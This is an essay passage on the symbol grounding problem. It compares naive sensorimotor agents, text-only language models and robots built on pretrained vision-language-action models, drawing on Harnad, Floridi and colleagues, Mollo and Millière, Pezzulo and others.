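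Pezzulo, in *Grounding Procedural and Declarative Knowledge in Sensorimotor Anticipation*, proposes that the brain reuses its predictive models. An animal needs to predict the results of its movements to control them. If it can run the same predictions without moving, it can find out what an action would reveal. *Tracing the Roots of Cognition in Predictive Processing* (Pezzulo, 2017) describes some kinds of thinking as "detached actions" of this sort.

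Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz's network has most of the parts that this requires. It predicts the next sensation from two position codes and the present sensation. To run it offline, the agent would feed each prediction back in as if it were a real sensation:

ŝ′ = pred(h, h′, s), then ŝ″ = pred(h′, h″, ŝ′).

Suppose the agent was looking at the jug when it lost its view of the table, and someone asks whether the cup is left of the jug. The agent could recall its last sensation, imagine moving its sensor left in small steps, and check whether any predicted sensation matches its record of the cup. Its answer would be about things it can't see, but would still depend on what it learned by moving.

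One practical problem is that errors build up when a network predicts from its own predictions, as they did when Terekhov and O'Regan's agent combined several jumps. Another is that the agent needs a memory of this particular table, because knowing what cups are like doesn't tell it where this one is. A predictor doesn't necessarily keep such a memory. For example, a hidden ball soon disappeared from V-JEPA 2's predictions.

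Cangelosi and Riga's robots already do a simple version of this when they run a known command with the motors disconnected and use the result to learn a new word. But they rehearse only forces and don't predict what would happen to the object. An arbitrary word can evoke an offline prediction when the thing it names is absent, but the prediction is not a symbol, because it resembles what it stands for.

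### Where sensorimotor learning would fit

In Harnad's scheme, sensorimotor learning belongs between the icons and the names. Harnad says in a footnote that movement is no doubt as important as perception, but he leaves it out, and his detectors learn their categories from feedback about names. An agent that had already sorted its experience into places and objects would need this feedback only to learn which word goes with each group. This would also weaken Taddeo and Floridi's objection that whoever labels the examples supplies the meaning.

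Riga, Cangelosi and Greco built a model that works in this order, although it doesn't learn from movement. One network sorts the inputs into groups without labels, and another then learns names for the groups. They report that grounding passed from the names of properties to new names for whole objects, as in the zebra example.

An agent could represent "left of" by combining several abilities that researchers have so far studied mostly in separate systems. Compensation would give it a map of places, and it would also need a separate record of each object and its position on the map. A detector could then take any two records and check the direction from one position to the other, and the agent could learn a word for the result. Because the detector takes any two records in either order, the agent could represent the jug as left of the cup even if it had only ever seen the cup left of the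 jug, which would satisfy Evans's requirement for this one relation.

The agent would still have to learn whose left the word refers to. Two agents on opposite sides of a table disagree about which of two objects is on the left, and in a naming game they would keep misunderstanding each other until at least one of them took the other's position into account. A map that showed only the agent's own viewpoint would not be enough. None of the experiments described so far has combined all these steps, and the robot arm that learned "right of" started with the spatial relations, so it didn't have to learn them, which is the hardest part.

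### "Seven" and "promise"

Many words have no obvious connection with movement or sensation. Steels gives "serendipity" and "holy water" as examples and says that perceptual methods will never ground them. Holy water looks and tastes like any other water, and is holy because a priest blessed it.

Harnad is more hopeful. He argues that if people can reliably sort games from things that aren't games, they must be relying either on features their senses can detect or on descriptions whose words eventually lead back to such features. Stramandinoli, Cangelosi and Marocco apply this idea to a simulated humanoid robot in *Towards the Grounding of Abstract Words*. The robot first learns basic actions and their names so that more general words can build on them.

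But Harnad's two options don't cover everything, and his own remarks about "and" and "all" show why. A person understands "and" by knowing which conclusions she may draw from a sentence that contains it, not by detecting a feature or decoding a description. Much of what people know about abstract words seems to be of this kind.

An agent might learn to recognise seven dots, but the word "seven" also applies to knocks, days and mistakes, which share no sensation. Movement may offer a better start. Godon and colleagues' robot found that four quarter turns bring it back to where it began, which depends on how many times it repeats an action and not on what it sees. An agent that noticed that seven steps out need seven steps back would have found the number in its own behaviour. It would still have to separate the number from the steps, use it to count other things, such as cups, and grasp that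 every number has another after it. That last rule goes beyond any finite set of movements, so sensorimotor invariants could only suggest it.

Sensorimotor learning does even less for "promise". A robot could learn that people who say "I promise" usually do what they said they would do. But weather forecasts are also usually right, and a wrong forecast doesn't break a promise. Explaining the difference requires words such as "owe" and "entitled", which are no easier to trace back to movement. The robot might learn these words by living among people who held it to its word and complained when it let them down, but a better map of the room would not help it learn them.

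## What this implies for language models and robots

Unlike a naive agent, which has sensors and motors but no words, a language model trained on text can use "promise" and "serendipity" correctly in almost any sentence but has never seen or moved anything. Engineers now combine language with sensors and motors by building robots on top of language models. These robots are much like the one in Searle's thought experiment, and we can ask what they have learned and where they learned it.

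### How current robots work

Most of these robots are controlled by a network that began as a vision-language model, trained on huge numbers of texts and images from the internet. Engineers then train it on recordings of robots at work until it can output movements, which makes it a "vision-language-action model". According to *Think Like a World Model, Act Like a VLA* (2026), engineers start from an existing network because it already contains a great deal of knowledge that helps a robot handle objects.

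Language models output words, so controlling a robot requires a way to produce the continuous numbers that describe movements. OpenVLA, an early open-source system, divides the range of each movement into bins and treats each bin as an extra word. The π series, from the company Physical Intelligence, adds a smaller second network, the "action expert". *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) explains that the action expert outputs several movements at a time and learns by a method called flow matching.

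Flow matching teaches a network to turn random numbers into plausible movements. Let a be a movement from a recording, z a random number, and t a number between 0 and 1. Training mixes a and z, and the network learns to output the difference between them:

aₜ = (1 − t)z + ta, v(aₜ, t, situation) ≈ a − z.

The situation consists of the camera images, the robot's posture and the instruction. Suppose a joint turned by 10 degrees in the recording and the random number is 2. Halfway between them, aₜ is 6, and the correct output is 8, the change from 2 to 10. To act, the robot starts from new random numbers and uses the network's outputs to adjust them in small steps until they specify a movement.

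The action expert has less than a fifth of the parameters in π0.7, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* lists 860 million parameters for the action expert and four billion for the language model. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the system can use kitchen appliances that are new to it, and that it enabled a new robot to fold laundry without any recordings of that robot doing so. The company describes these results as the first signs that the system can recombine skills to solve new problems.

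The robot's spatial knowledge comes from several sources. Its images arrive with the pixels already in their spatial order, which a naive agent would have to work out. Its internet training included pictures that people framed and captions they wrote. The recordings add postures, movements and people's descriptions of the tasks. Pezzulo and colleagues call this kind of training largely passive, because someone other than the robot selected the data.

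Some of the learning does resemble a naive agent's. In OpenVLA, a bin is at first just another word, so the network has to learn from the recordings even which movements are similar. But the two systems learn different things about movement:

- Naive agent: (sensation, posture, next posture) → next sensation
- Robot: (images, posture, instruction) → movement in the recording

A robot trained on recordings learns what the operator did in similar situations. It can copy those actions well without learning what would have happened if it had moved differently. *Think Like a World Model, Act Like a VLA* tries to address this by transferring the internal representations of a predictive world model into a small robot controller. If the theorem about general agents applies to robots, a robot that could achieve enough different long-term goals might have to contain predictions about the effects of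 its actions anyway.

General-purpose models can also control robots more directly. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* describes a controller built on π0.5, an earlier member of the π series, but assigns 14 of the simulated tasks to an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra had solved some tasks that this controller could not. Such agents can write control code or direct a separate controller that makes the movements, so the result is better evidence that Astra can plan household tasks than that it knows how a particular arm moves.

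### Three systems and five requirements

The table applies the five requirements for grounding to each kind of system. Its column for language models describes a simpler system than most current chatbots, which also accept images.

| Requirement | Naive agent | Language model trained on text | Robot built on a pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| States depend on things through its own senses and actions | Yes, mostly in simulation | No | Yes, while it is running |
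| States match the structure of things | Yes, in small worlds | In part | Probably |
| States are about one thing and not another | Doubtful, since places and pitches can look alike | Disputed | More likely than for the other two |
| It can be wrong by its own standard | Only about its next sensation | Disputed | Disputed |
| It can recombine states and use them when the thing is absent | Barely | Yes, in words | To some extent |

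The naive agent and the language model have nearly opposite strengths. The robot seems to combine them, but it may have only the language model's words and a set of copied movements. Whether it has more depends partly on whether the words meant anything before the robot got them.

### Grounding borrowed from people

In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue that the words had meaning only for people. Floridi is one of the two philosophers who devised the Z condition. The paper compares two routes from a question to a set of claims about the world.

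Suppose Alice wants to know what photosynthesis requires. Call her situation h. P_human(h) is the set of claims she could draw from reliable sources, and P_AI(h) is the set of claims she would draw from a language model's answer. The answer is "sound" if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

which means that it contains nothing the reliable sources don't support. "Light and carbon dioxide" is sound, although it leaves out water. "Light, carbon dioxide and soil" is not, and Floridi and colleagues count it as a hallucination.

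Alice can also go and look at a plant. The model has no such link to the world, because it takes in text and puts out text, and Alice interprets the result. The argument is then short:

1. A system grounds its symbols only through its own contact with the world, by perceiving, acting and answering to other people for what it says.
2. A language model has only text that people wrote, and people interpret its output.
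3. So whatever grounding the words have belongs to the people.

Floridi and colleagues conclude that language models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it. They say this makes hallucinations inevitable, because a system without access to Paris can't check whether the Eiffel Tower is there.

This last step is weaker than the rest. Soundness compares the model's answer with human sources, so a true claim that no source supports would also count as a hallucination, as Floridi and colleagues accept. The number of hallucinations therefore shows how often a model departs from what people have written. Like an unreliable witness, a model could do this often and still refer to things.

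Floridi and colleagues also apply the argument to systems with cameras. They discuss experiments by Wu and colleagues (2025), in which a matching scene or caption helped a model predict a word more than the patterns of words in text would explain. Wu and colleagues traced the effect to parts of the network that carry information from the scene to the word, and disabling some of those parts made the predictions worse. Floridi and colleagues reply that the model has only linked one representation to another, because digital images, like text, are made by people. They say much the same about robots, which process sensor data without having the kind of experience people have.

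That reply works for a photograph from the internet, which somebody chose to take. It works less well for a robot, because nobody composes the image that its camera records when its arm moves. Eyes also turn light into signals, so Floridi and colleagues need to explain why a nerve impulse gives access to the world when a pixel doesn't. They answer that people have experiences, but this makes their argument depend on consciousness, which the five requirements leave out. Floridi and colleagues accept that philosophers still dispute whether a richer connection between sensing and acting could one day be enough.

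### Harnad's thousand words

Harnad also denies that language models ground their words, but a robot could meet his standard. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), he counts the word "apple" as directly grounded for someone who can recognise and handle apples. Most words don't need direct grounding, because people can learn them from other words. He and his colleagues found that with about 1,000 grounded words, a learner could learn all the others in a dictionary from their definitions. But the learner has to ground those first words in some other way, because definitions alone would be circular.

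A blind person can learn a great deal about colour from sighted people. Harnad argues that she understands their descriptions because she has already grounded enough of the words in her own experience. A language model has not grounded any words, so her case does not show that it could learn about colour in the same way.

This makes the success of language models hard to explain. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad writes that nobody can honestly claim not to be surprised by what ChatGPT can do, and that nobody understands how it does it. He offers some "hunches" about what might help ChatGPT. One is that propositions in very large numbers may be "iconic", meaning that they resemble what they describe, even though the shape of a single word is arbitrary. Another is that networks may group similar things together as people do when they learn categories.

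If the hunch about resemblance is right, a language model matches the structure of the world much as a street map matches a town, because people who knew the place put the structure there. This would explain how the model can give good directions, but it would not show that the words mean anything to the model.

The best reply to Harnad is that people refer to many things they could never recognise or handle, such as quarks and vanished cities. He would answer that they refer to these things using words they have grounded directly. The disagreement is therefore about whether speakers need some experience of their own to ground what they learn from testimony, or whether the experience of the people it originally came from is enough.

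His view of robots has become harder to interpret. In 2023, he wrote that a language model that was also an autonomous robot "would have a shot at it" if it could learn to recognise and handle enough things. But in *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek* (2025), he calls "hybrid" a weasel word and says such a system is only a toddler with a dictionary. He insists that grounding has to start from the bottom, with sensing and acting.

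Current robots learn from text first and from handling objects later. But if direct grounding is defined as the capacity to recognise and handle things such as apples, then a robot that can do this has it, whatever the robot read beforehand. The order of learning might still matter in practice, because a robot that learned the words first could rely on them when it should be looking at the object.

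### Reference without a body

The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think text alone may be enough for grounding. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they separate five things that people call grounding. A representation of a dog might be connected to actual dogs, to remembered sights and sounds of dogs, to words such as "pet", to a database of facts about dogs, or to what the other person in a conversation means by "dog". They consider only the first, reference, essential. The others either connect representations with each other or assume that some representations already have meaning. On this view, Harnad's link between words and sensory categories doesn't solve the problem by itself, because something still has to connect the sensory categories to actual dogs.

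Mollo and Millière present the case against language models through a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two castaways on separate islands talk by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers each castaway in the other's place. In Mollo and Millière's version, the castaways may never notice. The octopus has no idea what a coconut is, so its messages about coconuts seem to have meaning only for the castaways.

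Mollo and Millière argue that an internal state refers to something if it meets two conditions:

1. The state carries information about that thing, possibly through a long chain of causes.
2. Evolution, learning or training kept the state because it carried that information.

Language models meet the first condition because people write about a world that affects them. As for the second, companies train chatbots further to give accurate answers, and whether an answer is accurate depends on how the world is. If the castaways fed the octopus only when its advice about coconuts worked, it would keep the internal states that tracked facts about coconuts. By this account, its messages would be about coconuts, even though it had never seen one. Mollo and Millière add that this would not mean the system understood anything.

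In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) objects that this theory seems plausible because of animals such as the frog, which goes hungry if it snaps at shadows instead of flies. Training, by contrast, keeps a language model's states because people approve of the text they produce. If the people rating the answers share a false belief, training will favour states that repeat it. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection to the world comes from the raters.

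This objection is serious because it suggests that the states have the function of tracking approval, but it doesn't apply to every kind of training. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) points out that some language models learn from their own outputs after a verifier has filtered them. If the output is a program and the verifier runs it to see whether it works, the result doesn't depend on anyone's approval. The case for reference is therefore stronger for programs than for cups, because this kind of verifier can't inspect a cup.

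Quigley and Maynard reach a similar conclusion in their audit of grounding. They find that language models give answers that fit the world fairly well and usually handle small changes in wording well on linguistic tasks. But the models have had no grounded interaction, so their training has not selected them for success at tasks in the world. Mollo and Millière would say that rating answers for accuracy does some of that selecting.

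Mollo and Millière's theory also implies that a body alone is not enough to ground a language model's words. If engineers attach the model to a robot only to translate instructions into commands, its words don't gain any new reference. Mollo and Millière think vision-language-action models are more interesting, because training keeps some internal states that help the system choose actions to bring about a certain result, and keeps them for that reason.

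Whether a robot meets the second condition directly depends on how it learns. If it only copies recordings, training keeps the states that reproduce a recorded movement, whether or not that movement would work for this robot. The movement worked for the robot in the recording, so the link to the world is again indirect. A robot that practised for itself and kept only what got the cup onto the shelf would meet the condition directly.

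Mollo and Millière also suggest that an artificial system could have content that doesn't correspond to any human concept. For example, a naive agent that can adjust its sensitivity to light would treat brightness as a dimension of space. An experimenter who looked only for three dimensions inside the agent could easily misunderstand what it had learned.

### Acting in a digital world

Ma and Narayanan agree that a body is unnecessary, but for a different reason. They define intelligence as having motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes and the ability to learn from experience. They argue that a system could have all four in a purely digital environment, provided something outside its symbols gives those symbols consistent values. Motivation, for instance, requires the system to rank some states above others, and symbols alone don't provide a ranking.

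Ma and Narayanan first say that all four abilities require grounding, but later say that prediction doesn't, since language models predict text very well without it. This inconsistency doesn't undermine their conclusion, because if intelligence requires every ability on the list, grounding is necessary as long as one of them requires it. But the conclusion depends on which abilities are listed, and someone who thinks intelligence includes a feel for physical things will reject it.

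Ma and Narayanan give the example of a language model that tries to earn money online. It writes its own tools, sells small programs and checks which methods pay best. A cooperative person transfers money and gets past websites that block bots, but all the ideas have to come from the model. An agent like this would have good evidence about websites and payments, because it could act on them and observe the results, but it would have no such evidence about physical objects such as cups. Ma and Narayanan concede that physical intuition may require a body, but argue that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition.

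Ma and Narayanan define embodiment as presence in the physical world. By that definition, Terekhov and O'Regan's agent on its tray has no body, because the tray exists only inside a program. Most research on naive agents therefore supports Ma and Narayanan's claim that a system can learn by acting without being physical. Such an agent needs a world that responds to its actions according to consistent rules.

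Pezzulo and colleagues start from animals. Their argument has three main premises:

1. Animals learn what their actions do long before any of them learns a word.
2. A child who learns the word "fragile" attaches it to what she already knows about handling things.
3. Animals have needs, so some results are good or bad for them from the start.

Current robots typically begin with language, learn about action later and have no needs of their own. Pezzulo and colleagues think this is why engineers have to connect words the robot already has, such as "be careful with this fragile cup", to careful movements, a problem that children don't face.

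An obvious reply is that two systems can reach the same knowledge by different routes. Pezzulo and colleagues themselves say that active and passive learning may converge on similar representations of space, and that nobody yet knows which features of animal learning are essential. The premise about needs is harder to answer because it concerns what the finished system is like rather than how it learned. A robot that has copied a thousand careful movements will handle a cup well, but it has no needs of its own that breaking the cup would affect.

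### Spatial structure from text

There is good evidence that text can provide at least part of the structure. Ma and Narayanan cite *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024), by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, as evidence that language models develop linear representations of space, in which a weighted sum of a model's internal values gives an estimate of where a place is. Writers often mention which towns are near each other or on the same coast, and representing these relations helps a model predict such sentences.

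The Manhattan taxi network learned as language models do, by predicting the next item in a sequence, though it is not a general language model. When the experimenters changed its internal record of where the taxi was, it usually chose the right move for the new location. This is better evidence than a formula that can read locations from the network, because such a formula also partly worked on an untrained copy. According to Mollo and Millière, networks trained on board game moves also encode the position of the pieces in ways that affect their output.

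A language model can acquire and use spatial structure without sensors. If it already has this structure, sensorimotor learning is useful only if it adds something else.

Sensorimotor experience would, for example, let a language model learn which side is left and which is right. Suppose a model has read that most people write with their right hand, that clock hands move to the right as they pass twelve, and that someone facing north has east on her right. These sentences would also fit a mirror image of the world with left and right swapped. Apart from descriptions of some particle physics experiments, no amount of text would reveal which of the two worlds it described. A robot can learn which side to call left once someone says "left" and points.

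Mollo and Millière could reply that the model's word "left" still refers to left, because the people who wrote the texts used it for that side. That may be true, but then the word's history, rather than the structure the model has learned, fixes what it refers to.

Sensorimotor learning would also help a robot learn about its own body. A model can contain information about the layout of a city and the usual place for cups in a kitchen without containing information about which command moves a particular robot's hand towards a cup. Recordings supply that information for the robots that appear in them. If someone knocks the camera askew or replaces a joint with a longer one, the old recordings no longer match the robot. A robot that could learn which of its movements cancel which sensory changes could adapt without new recordings.

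### What research on naive agents contributes

Research on naive agents shows that a learner can acquire some of the structure of space without any prior concept of it. Godon and colleagues' robot did this by checking only whether sensor readings were equal. This counts against the claim that spatial concepts must come from a designer or from language. But the result is limited to worlds such as a picture under a small camera, and even there the robot's steps had to match its pixels.

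The research also suggests a way to test how much a larger system depends on what its designers build in. Engineers could scramble the motor commands of a robot built on a pretrained model, so that each command moved an unfamiliar combination of joints. They could then compare how many recordings the robot needed before it worked again with how many an identical network needed without training on internet data. If the pretrained robot needed far fewer, its general knowledge of space would have helped it learn to control an unfamiliar body. If both needed the same number, that knowledge would probably be of little use for controlling a body. Scrambling the pixels as well would show how much both networks depend on the normal arrangement of pixels in an image.

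Finally, if researchers find a map inside a language model or another network, its structure alone doesn't show what it represents. The agent that lives among sounds can have exactly the same records as the one that moves under a lamp. Pezzulo and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in the brains of rats. In the experiment, rats pressed a lever to start a tone whose pitch gradually changed, and let go when it reached a target. Neurons that respond to particular places when a rat explores can also respond to particular pitches during this task. Someone who saw only the activity of those neurons could not be sure whether the rat was crossing a room or listening to a tone.

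None of this shows that a large model needs sensorimotor invariants. The naive agents learned without text, so their success doesn't show that learning from text fails. They have not been tested against pretrained robots on the same task, and nobody knows whether their methods would work in a real kitchen. The pretrained robots' success doesn't count against the theory either, because those robots start with ordered images and with the work of people who already understood space.

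For a direct comparison, researchers would put two robots with identical bodies in the same room. One would learn from recordings and the other by exploring. The researchers would then compare the robots' internal maps and change those maps to see how each robot behaved. If Pezzulo and colleagues are right that the two kinds of learning may converge, the maps could be much the same.
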